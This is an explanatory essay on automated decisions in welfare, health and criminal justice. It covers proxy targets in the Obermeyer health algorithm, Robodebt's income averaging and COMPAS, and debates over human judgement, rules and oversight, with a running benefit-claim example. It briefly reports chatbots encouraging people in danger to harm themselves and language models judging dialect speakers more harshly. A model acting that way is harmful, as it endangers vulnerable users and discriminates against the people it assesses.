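The program predicted costs well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A hospital that compared the program's predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients have more trouble getting to appointments even when they are insured, and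 many Black patients have less trust in the health system or get different treatment from doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

The count of illnesses is also a proxy for need, since doctors can only diagnose people they see. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.31 a year against 4.94. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed as a result, the true gap was wider than the researchers found.

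To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new programs on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each program ranked highest.

| What the program predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
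| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which accounted for more illness and less spending. Whether that is an improvement depends on the programme's aims, one of which was to save money. However, Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not lower costs overall.

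In a simulation from the same study, removing the bias raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. It used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no program can know in advance, so the results from the retrained programs are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

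Doctors could correct for the scores, because they could choose among the patients referred to them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. A random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the study found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have produced 26.9%.

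The researchers took their results to the program's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and changed nothing else in the method. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The experiment used existing data, and when the study came out they were still working on a version for hospitals.

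### A year's income divided by 26

No document directly shows how much care a patient needs, so a health system has to use a proxy. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a proxy for people's earnings, although payslips show them.

Australian law bases social security benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office holds employers' reports of pay, but a report may give only a total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme used these totals. The Department of Human Services spread a person's annual pay evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with the income the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If the person did not prove this, the department demanded the money back.

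Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13. To keep the sums simple, say that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. The worker truthfully declares no income in the jobless half of the year and receives 13 × 600 = A$7,800. The software would calculate:

average income = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

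benefit due = 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150 a fortnight

apparent overpayment = 13 × (600 − 150) = A$5,850

With the 10% penalty that the department added to debts, the demand comes to A$6,435. The worker owes nothing.

Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, and claimed the full benefit for 13 fortnights without declaring any income, would also have A$26,000 of income in the tax records, but this person really would have been overpaid A$5,850. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular earnings. An expert who reported to the official inquiry wrote in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, that assuming steady earnings was particularly poor for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

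The debts could be wrong even when the tax totals were accurate. Some people logged on and confirmed that their employer's name and their pay for the year were correct. The system then averaged the pay figure and raised a debt, without warning them beforehand.

*Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the Tasmanian Times's reprint of the inquiry's findings, describes how the department removed its own staff from the process. Previously, a mismatch with the tax data only started an investigation. Each year, staff reviewed the 20,000 or so files with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more exact pay details.

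Under Robodebt, the department planned to work through 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly without staff. It left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online, and told its officers to send callers back to the website. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

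The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

Officials had known about the problem since 2014, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts on the available information. In effect, the Ombudsman had checked the software against the department's rules, which were themselves wrong.

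Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because an average cannot prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The department followed their instructions in those cases but kept averaging income in the rest. It did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings.

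The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had been dishonest and colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

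The government has refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million under a first class action settlement. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a new settlement, which adds A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. After A$35 million for the company that funded the case and some smaller deductions, they will receive roughly A$3,500 each on average, though individual sums will vary widely. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) suggested a fixed payment of between A$750 and A$1,750 for people who had repaid a debt based wholly on averaging, and up to A$50,000 for people whose debt had made them ill. If a debt contributed to someone's death, close relatives and partners can claim if the death made them ill. According to Services Australia's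 *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028.

In 2015, the government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost of the scheme to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

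### Arrests as a measure of offending

A court deciding whether to release someone may want to know whether that person will commit another crime. COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, instead predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", according to its documentation. Jacobs and Wallach note that this measure leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes arrests of people who committed no crime.

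Imagine two districts, North and South. In each district, courts release 1,000 defendants, and 300 of them commit another offence. Police patrol North heavily and arrest 60% of those who reoffend, but in South they arrest only 30%. If there are no false arrests, North has 180 arrests and South has 90. A tool that learns from these arrests will put the average risk at 18% in North and 9% in South.

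A statistician now tests the tool on the next year's defendants. If nothing has changed, police again arrest 180 in North and 90 in South, and the predictions are exactly right. Nothing in the test shows that people in the two districts reoffend at the same rate. The reason lies in how the arrest rate comes about:

arrest rate = reoffending rate × share of reoffenders arrested

In North, this is 30% × 60% = 18%. But 20% × 90% is also 18%, as are many other combinations. The arrest records give only the product, so a larger sample would estimate the 18% more precisely but still not show which combination is correct.

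Removing the district from the tool's inputs may not help much. Most risk tools also use a person's criminal history, and someone in North who has offended as often as someone in South will tend to have more arrests on file. Comparing the tool with a competing tool doesn't help either if that one was also trained on arrests. The two scores would agree, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security.

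The public argument about COMPAS and race had the same limit. ProPublica showed that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer answered that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Jacobs and Wallach see this as a dispute between two ideas of fairness, and a score generally cannot satisfy both when the groups' reoffending rates differ. But both sides took reoffending from official records, so neither side could tell how much of the recorded difference came from people's behaviour and how much from policing.

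To separate the two, researchers need information outside the arrest records, such as anonymous surveys that ask people what offences they have committed, or surveys of victims. These surveys have their own errors, since people forget or lie and victims often do not know who the offender was.

The measurement argument alone does not establish Jacobs and Wallach's conclusion that a tool trained on arrests can only make racist policing worse. How accurately arrests reflect offending depends on the offence and the place. Where police catch nearly everyone who commits a certain crime, arrests follow offending closely. Courts also consider other risks, such as a defendant missing a hearing. Court records show who attended, so a tool that predicts missed hearings has a much better target. Missed hearings would still be a proxy if the court were really worried about defendants fleeing, because people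 also miss hearings when they are ill or mistake the date.

### When a wrong target can be corrected

Defenders of scoring reply that every institution measures by proxy, including those that use no software. A doctor who judges need by how often patients come to the surgery will overlook those who can't get there, which is much the same mistake as judging need by cost. The doctor may never have put this rule into words, and nobody can make the doctor decide last year's cases again by a different one. Because a program's target is written down, Obermeyer and colleagues could replace it, run the program again and count the difference. They conclude that biases of this kind can be fixed by choosing a better target to predict, without any new statistical technique.

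The reply is convincing for the health program, but the circumstances were favourable. The researchers had the inputs and the scores, which companies usually keep private. They also had the hospital's diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could compare cost with another measure of need. The manufacturer was willing to try a different target.

It is much weaker with arrests. Anyone who reads the documentation for COMPAS can see what the tool predicts. But there is no full record of offences to replace the arrests, so a developer who accepted the criticism would have nothing clearly better to train on.

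In Robodebt, the law required a better measure than averaging, but the department was unwilling to use it. Averaging was cheap because nobody at the department had to obtain payslips, and most of the promised savings depended on that. Lawyers, tribunal members and journalists pointed out the fault, but the department did not give up averaging until 2019. A stated target makes a mistake easier to prove, but someone still needs the power to make the agency correct it.

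Stating a target also gives people a reason to aim at it. After school districts rated teachers on their pupils' test results, some schools manipulated their scores. An agency that publishes its target therefore has to keep checking whether the proxy still reflects what it is meant to measure.

Novak's agency could check its score without waiting for a lawsuit. It could give experienced adjudicators 400 past claims drawn at random, some paid and some refused, without showing them the original decisions. The adjudicators would telephone the worker and the employer and decide each claim again. If they found that many of the claims with four points were sound, the agency would know that its score had been repeating old mistakes. At two hours a claim, the review would take one adjudicator about five months.

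## The argument that some decisions need a person's judgement

Ana Novak's agency could add a box for people who asked their employer for a change before resigning, and it could rebuild its score on claims that adjudicators had decided afresh by telephone. Next month, someone will still resign for a reason that no box covers. Some critics conclude that repairs to forms and scores will never be enough, and that for certain decisions a person has to be able to decide. Their argument has five premises:

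1. Every record leaves out some facts about the case.
2. In some cases, a missing fact settles what the right decision is.
3. The system can respond only to the record.
4. A person can notice such a fact and give it proper weight.
5. Institutions owe people a decision that is open to the facts of their own case.

Therefore, a person must be able to decide.

Few people dispute that records are incomplete. But the first four premises show only that a person would get some cases right that the system gets wrong, and the same person might do worse on the rest. Critics can conclude that every claimant is entitled to a person's judgement only by relying on the claim about what institutions owe people. The argument also concerns what a person *can* notice, and an official with forty files to clear by the end of the day may notice very little.

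### Four versions of the argument

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and his own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum replied in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people know some things only because they have lived a human life. He also argued that we ought not to give computers certain tasks even if they could do them, including those that call for respect and understanding between people.

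The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith put more weight on what machines lack. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which for Smith means deliberating with a commitment to the world and not just to one's description of it. Software that reckons processes only code 30 in Novak's case, while an adjudicator with judgement knows that the code stands for a woman who left a warehouse job, that it may misdescribe her, and that such an error would matter. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, writing in MIT Sloan Management Review, add that judgement draws on imagination and empathy, which gives it a moral side that calculation lacks.

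In *To Live in Their Utopia* (2021), Ali Alkhatib, a researcher in human-computer interaction, tried to explain why automated decisions are sometimes absurd. In a post about the paper, *utopia and loose threads*, he gives the example of his own step counts, which dropped for two weeks. He knew that he had just moved house and was in quarantine, but the step counts could not show that. A model has to explain each thing in its data by other things in the data. If the data leave out slavery and its aftermath, the model will attribute one person's $8 and a neighbour's $250,000 to something else, such as a postcode. *To Live in Their Utopia* makes a similar point about models that ignore transgender identity, which in effect require trans people to shed it.

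An earlier paper by Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019), compares such software with the police officers and caseworkers who apply policy to individual people. An official who meets an unusual case can rethink what the policy means before deciding, whereas software decides first and its developers may correct it later.

Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes a cash-aid programme in Jordan that rejects any family whose car is less than five years old. Some families need a car to fetch water and firewood, so a car that counts as a sign of wealth under this rule may instead reflect poverty in a remote place.

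Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, gives the fullest account of what institutions might owe people. He calls it individual justice, the idea that someone should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide this. He also recognises that it can conflict with consistency and creates a new unfairness if some people get a human's attention and others don't.

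### Rules that are wrong on purpose

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer spent much of his career defending decisions that ignore relevant facts. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), he describes a rule as a generalisation that its makers know will be wrong in some cases. Many US states let people drive at sixteen because they want responsible drivers, but this age limit excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some irresponsible sixteen-year-olds. An official who decided case by case would treat the limit as a rule of thumb and ignore it whenever it gave the wrong result. If the limit is a real rule, the official has a reason to refuse a fifteen-year-old even if that applicant would drive responsibly.

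People accept such mistakes partly to limit the power of whoever decides. Schauer compares a police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles an hour with one whose instructions are to "ensure safe driving". The first officer only measures speeds, while the second also decides what counts as safe, so drivers are subject to that officer's opinions. Courts accept a similar trade-off when they follow precedent. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer argues that precedent often makes judges ignore relevant differences between cases for the sake of stability and predictability, although it is usually described as treating like cases alike.

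A missing fact can therefore determine what would be best for one claimant but not what the law requires. If the legislature had said that nobody who resigns gets benefit, the stroke and the refused shift would make no difference to Novak's claim. She could complain about the law, but even a sympathetic adjudicator could not award her benefit.

In the example, however, the legislature asked whether she had good cause, an open standard that calls for considering exactly these facts. The agency's form replaced that standard with a rule about codes and documents that no legislator had voted for. Schauer's argument is a good defence of speed limits and age limits, but a poor one of software that makes a standard stricter without anyone announcing the change.

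An experiment in *Science Advances* suggests that applying a rule to descriptions often gives stricter results than asking people whether the rule was broken. The researchers asked one group of people to describe photographs of outfits, for instance by noting a short skirt, and then applied an office dress code to the descriptions. They showed another group the dress code and asked which outfits broke it. The second group found fewer violations, and a program trained on the descriptions was harsher than one trained on the judgements. The same happened with school meals and online comments. Aparna Balagopalan and her co-authors suggest that people take more care when a mistake could harm someone, as Scientific American reports. The experiment shows that describing first and applying the rule afterwards gives different results from judging directly, though it cannot show that the more lenient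 group was right.

Schauer also describes a middle way, which he thinks is roughly how American judges behave. They follow the rule unless a quick glance, or "peek", reveals a very strong reason not to. He notes that exempting a guide dog from a "no dogs" rule seems a smaller assertion of power than stretching the rule to cover bears. An agency could copy this by letting software apply the rule and letting officials make exceptions in the claimant's favour. But officials would have to look beyond the coded record, because Novak's file shows code 30 and no document, just as a thousand other files do.

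### Judging one person by what others did

Schauer developed a second objection in his 2003 book, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. Human judgement also relies on generalisations, although people who demand individual treatment tend to assume that a human decision-maker provides it. An adjudicator who believes Novak because she answers without hesitating is relying on a theory, probably a poor one, about how honest people talk. Most people accept that insurers base premiums on what similar drivers have done, an example Schauer used in Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004). *Generalizing Disability*, a review of the 2003 book, summarises its thesis as the claim that classification is inevitable and can be desirable.

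No official, then, can deliver Binns's individual justice if it is taken literally. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) describes a more modest ideal. On Geddes's account, law has earned its credibility by evaluating individuals carefully enough to get close to the real person, whereas predictive algorithms take their authority from facts about populations. Getting close is a matter of degree, so an institution can generalise and still be willing to hear that the generalisation doesn't fit someone. That willingness seems to be the most anyone can reasonably claim as a right.

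It also matters whether the decision is about the future or the past. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), a law article that mostly opposes the critics, borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen was actually another colour, the owner was unlucky, but something must be wrong with the friend's eyesight. The friend's belief depends on what the screen showed, while the owner would have believed it was blue regardless.

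Novak's score resembles the owner's guess, because staff used to refuse 62 of every 100 claims with four points, and that figure would be the same whatever had happened at the warehouse. Nobody can object that a forecast, such as whether a defendant will miss a hearing, relies only on statistics, because the future can't be observed. But Novak has already left, and one telephone call might establish why. Huq applies the distinction only to decisions meant to blame or deter, and points out that software can also receive evidence about the individual. That is fair, since the complaint is about using a statistic when somebody could have asked, and it would apply equally to a human adjudicator who refused Novak on the same figures.

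### Formulas against experts

The strongest evidence against relying on people comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to predict, for example, whether a patient would relapse or a student would pass. In the clinical method an expert thinks the case over, while in the mechanical method someone puts the facts into a formula or table. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing the two, depending on how strictly one selected them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

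Later reviews also found that formulas generally predicted as well as experts or better. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts were better in eight. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies from 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall, with a 13% advantage in its most stringent sample.

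Defenders of human judgement often reply with one of Meehl's own examples. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Meehl agreed, but he thought that experts make such exceptions far too often, and that most of them make the forecast worse.

The example fits Novak's case well, since her father's stroke is rare, decisive and easy to verify. Most of the studies dealt with forecasts in which no single fact was decisive, so they mainly tested how well people weigh many small clues. They provide much less evidence about whether an adjudicator can find out that a supervisor refused a later shift. Grove and Meehl thought that the experts' eight wins came from chance and from the experts having more information than the formula.

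The experts in many of the other studies also had extra information and still did no better, which weakens the reply. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. An interview is the obvious way to learn what the file leaves out (U in the earlier notation), but it also exposes the interviewer to charm, nerves and accents (ε), and people are bad at telling the two apart.

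Reviewers since the 1960s have also distinguished collecting information from combining it, and people seem to be good at the first and poor at the second. This suggests that a caseworker could ask Novak why she left, record the answer properly, and leave the weighing to a formula. That arrangement would suit forecasts, but it works less well when someone gives a reason that nobody foresaw, because the formula has no weight for it.

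People also disagree with one another more than their managers expect. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that gave the same cases to several underwriters. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum decisions, found that Colombians in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Each applicant had a hearing before a person who could listen to anything they said, but for many of them the result depended on which judge they were assigned.

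Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, complains that critics of AI tend to compare it with a wise and attentive human judge whom few organisations employ. Her examples of actual human judgement include the NASA managers and engineers who came to treat warning signs as normal before the Challenger disaster. For Novak, the relevant comparison is with an adjudicator at her agency on an ordinary day. Many critics do skip this comparison, but they could reply that noise in officials' decisions is a reason to train officials, give them time and have a second person look at hard cases, as well as a reason to replace them.

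### Systems that read the whole file

The premise about what the system can respond to has aged worst. Weizenbaum was writing about programs that matched keywords, and most official software worked on fixed fields for decades afterwards. A current language model can read the whole of Novak's file, including a photograph of a handwritten shift rota, perhaps more reliably than a tired adjudicator. Some agencies still choose to limit their systems to tick-boxes, but the technology no longer requires it, so critics who say that a machine can process nothing else are out of date.

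In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* (2025), DeVita considers doctors who have to triage the victims of a large road accident. DeVita argues that moral knowledge grows out of years of dealing with other people, that a language model has no such experience, and that the mixture of facts and values in the emergency room is "too complex to compute". DeVita also presents the opposing view of Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, who would survey people about which features matter in a decision such as who gets a kidney, remove those that reflect bias, and train a system on the result.

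DeVita may be right that a model does not understand triage as a doctor does. But a patient mainly needs the right decision, and someone has to show that the model's lack of experience leads to worse decisions. DeVita's evidence is a handful of conversations in which chatbots encouraged people in danger to harm themselves or others. These conversations are good reasons to be cautious about chatbots, but they do not show that a model would triage injured people worse than an overwhelmed doctor would.

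An experiment by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, *Judge AI* (2025), comes closer to a test. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. Sympathy swayed the judges, and changing the model's instructions did not make it behave like them. People who admire judgement will say that the judges saw a human being, while people who worry about noise will say that they let a legally irrelevant portrayal of the defendant influence a ruling. The experiment cannot show which view is correct, because it has no independent standard for the right ruling.

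Software that reads everything can also be influenced by irrelevant details, such as a person's dialect, that a coded form, for all its faults, would leave out. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked for verdicts in hypothetical trials. The models convicted speakers of African American English more often, though nothing in the texts concerned the crime.

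Three things survive of the original premise, to different degrees.

No reader of a file, human or machine, can find facts that nobody has written down or said. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to three language models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full text. The researchers also asked 1,298 members of the public to imagine being the patient and consult the same models. The participants identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without a model, partly because they left out details they didn't know were important. Claimants do this too, and Novak might never mention the shift unless somebody asks.

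Software can now ask further questions, as a person can. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had actors playing patients consult either a Google language model or one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, across 159 scenarios. The model asked its own questions and reached more accurate diagnoses than the doctors. The doctors were not used to working by text, and the actors had scripts, so the missing facts were ready for anyone who asked. Even so, it is hard to maintain that only people can take a history. An agency's software usually lacks the authority to telephone the warehouse, hold the claim open until the hospital writes, or accept a kind of evidence that the form doesn't list. Many agencies withhold that authority from their human staff too.

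**Answerability.** A model can write out reasons for refusing Novak, and they may be better than an adjudicator's. But nobody can cross-examine the model under oath, discipline it or expect it to regret a mistake. Smith would add that the model has nothing at stake in being right. This doesn't settle where in the process the answerable person should be. Investigators eventually held individual officials responsible for Robodebt, but that took years, and people with wrong debts needed someone to answer for the error that month.

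### A better machine instead of a person

Huq accepts that automated decisions go wrong but rejects human review as the remedy. His article begins with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check and was refused housing assistance, until "one conscientious human being" checked the result and found that the system had flagged her in error. Huq thinks such stories are misleading because they leave out everyone for whom human review would have made things worse.

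He first clears up what the demand amounts to. People choose a system's data, its target and its cut-off, so every automated decision already has human judgement in it. Those who want a human decision must therefore want one at a particular moment, after the system has dealt with the individual. Huq then gives several reasons to doubt that this helps:

- Reviewers introduce new errors as well as removing old ones.
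- The people who appeal may be those with money, education or nerve, and not those with sound claims.
- Where the law lists the facts that count, other facts make no difference, however carefully someone listens.
- If the record lacks something important, adding it for everybody does more good than correcting it for those who complain.

The first two points lend themselves to a calculation. Take the thousand claimants with identical records from earlier, all refused, of whom 300 have sound claims. Suppose that a share *a* of those 300 appeal, that a share *b* of the other 700 do, and that the reviewer decides any appeal correctly with probability *h*. The reviewer then puts right 300ah refusals and wrongly pays 700b(1 − h) claims, so review reduces the number of errors only if

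300ah > 700b(1 − h)

If people with sound claims and people with unsound claims appeal equally often, the reviewer has to be right more than 70% of the time. If those with sound claims appeal twice as often, 54% is enough, but if they appeal half as often, the reviewer needs 82%. These figures treat both errors as equally harmful. If refusing a sound claim does twice as much harm as paying an unsound one, the 70% threshold falls to 54%. Huq's warning is serious but not decisive, because a reviewer who can telephone both sides ought to reach 70%, although one who only rereads the file may not.

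Huq also gives an example from US federal courts, where, until 2005, judges had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm. The Supreme Court then made the guidelines advisory, and differences between judges grew sharply, doubling by one estimate. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This shows that discretion can make sentences vary more, but more variation does not necessarily mean more wrong sentences, and there is no list of correct sentences to check against.

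Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human decision. He means a decision made by a system that does not rely on flawed data, meets the standards of its industry and respects due process, privacy and equality. Audits and lawsuits would enforce the right for everyone the system deals with.

The proposal would have helped the Black patients whose kidney estimates were too high, and everyone who received a Robodebt letter. It would do less for the 300 people whose claims were sound. A score that gives each of the thousand claims a 70% chance of being unsound is accurate about the group, but if decisions follow the score, all thousand are refused. Huq answers that a mistake alone wrongs nobody, and points out that criminal courts tolerate some wrongful convictions when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. But those courts tolerate the errors that remain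 after the defendant has had a chance to speak and to appeal, so it is odd to use their tolerance as an argument for doing without that chance.

Individual appeals can also show an agency what its record is missing. Robodebt is an awkward example for both sides. Tribunal members who looked at single cases saw that averaging proved nothing, which an audit against the department's own rules had not revealed. The department then corrected those cases but kept averaging in the rest, which is the kind of piecemeal justice that Huq dislikes.

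The two sides agree more than the names of their proposed rights suggest. Huq would not use machines where there is no sound measure of the thing to be predicted, or where the decision has an ethical component. Whether caring for a father is a good enough reason to leave a job looks like an ethical question. Under a "good cause" standard, Huq probably could not let a machine decide Novak's claim, though he could if the legislature had settled the question with a list of acceptable reasons.

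### Accuracy and respect

People who want a human to decide may want better decisions, or they may want the institution to treat them with respect. These reasons are easy to confuse because a careless refusal is both a poor decision and a disrespectful one. Suppose that Novak's agency had software that was right exactly as often as its adjudicators. Someone who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer an adjudicator, but Weizenbaum would still object to using the software.

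All the studies from Meehl onwards concern accuracy, and so do Huq's arguments about appeals. Even if they showed that human hearings make decisions less accurate, hearings might still be worth having because they show respect for the claimant. But anyone who defends hearings on this ground has to say so, and has to admit that showing this respect leads to more wrong decisions, which will harm other claimants.

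Much of what people call unfair in machine decisions is a worry about accuracy. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked ordinary Americans to rate legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer, mainly because they believed a human would reach a more accurate result and consider the case more thoroughly. Doubts about whether the litigant could have a say mattered less. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons that people could follow. In some versions of the experiment, an AI judge with these features seemed no less fair than a human one without them. If the objection is largely about accuracy, some of the demand for a person will fade as people come to trust the machines, or grow if the machines prove unreliable.

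Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply. A language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive. Participants who suspected that a person had used AI rated the reply lower. Since the replies all came from the same source, the difference must lie in what people think it means for a person to have written them. The effect may not carry over in full to benefit decisions, which are not messages of sympathy, but it suggests that some of what a claimant gets from a human hearing is attention from another person, which better software cannot supply.

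Preferences also depend on the task. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of US adults, about seven in ten said that AI should have at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims. A similar share said that it should have no role in advising people about their faith. Searching for fraud is different from deciding that a particular person committed it, so the fraud result is weak evidence that people would accept automated refusals.

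Huq doubts that respect for claimants is always a reason to prefer a human decision-maker. A claimant may have to explain an illness or a failed marriage to a stranger who is bored, hurried or contemptuous, and who can refuse the claim. Huq mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and thinks that people on benefits, who face a good deal of stigma, might feel the same. Some surely would, so an agency could let claimants choose between a person and a machine, at least for the interview. Novak, for example, might well prefer typing her father's diagnosis into a form to saying it aloud to a caseworker.

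She would probably feel differently about the refusal. By then she has a reply to make, and she needs someone who can change the decision. An official who listens kindly but cannot reopen the claim does not improve the decision or show her much respect.

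## What counts as human intervention, and when the law requires it

Ana Novak's agency could answer its critics by having the software only recommend refusals and requiring an officer to click "approve" before any letter goes out. If the officer handles 200 recommendations an hour, each gets 18 seconds, which is enough time to see code 30 and a score of four but not to learn about the stroke. If a call to a claimant takes six minutes, five calls in an hour would leave about nine seconds for each of the other files, and ten would take up the whole hour.

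In many countries, the legality of the agency's process and Novak's right to have someone review the decision can both depend on whether a person decided her claim.

### Four roles

An adjudicator could have decided Novak's claim using the score as advice, an official could have approved the system's output, or a judge could have heard an appeal. A person can also monitor decisions as they take effect. An easy way to tell these four roles apart is to ask what happens when the person is absent.

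| Role | What the officer does | If the officer is off sick |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice | Reads the file, forms a view and treats the score as one piece of evidence | Nobody decides the claims |
| Approving each output | Accepts or stops a decision that the software has drafted | The drafts wait |
| Monitoring | Watches decisions take effect and steps in when one looks wrong | The decisions take effect anyway |
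| Reconsidering on request | Looks again at a decision because the claimant has objected | The refusals stand and the objections wait |

An agency can say "an officer takes the decision" whether the officer adjudicates the case with a system's score as advice or approves a result the system has already produced. The adjudicator works from the facts and could decide without seeing the score, while the approver starts with the result and looks for a reason to stop it.

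Approving and monitoring differ in what happens when the person does nothing. An approver who is unsure about a file can leave it, and the claimant is no worse off apart from the delay. If someone monitoring the system hesitates, the refusal goes out. Engineers often call the approver a human "in the loop" and the monitor a human "on the loop".

Reconsideration on request reaches only the people who ask for it, which was Huq's complaint about appeals. But the officer who reconsiders a case knows that somebody disputes it and usually knows why. Novak would mention the refused shift in a letter of objection, whereas an approver would not find it in the file.

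The officer who handles 200 files an hour is an approver by job description. In practice the work may be closer to monitoring, since anyone with 18 seconds per file will stop only at those that look odd and let most through, including ones like Novak's that look ordinary.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

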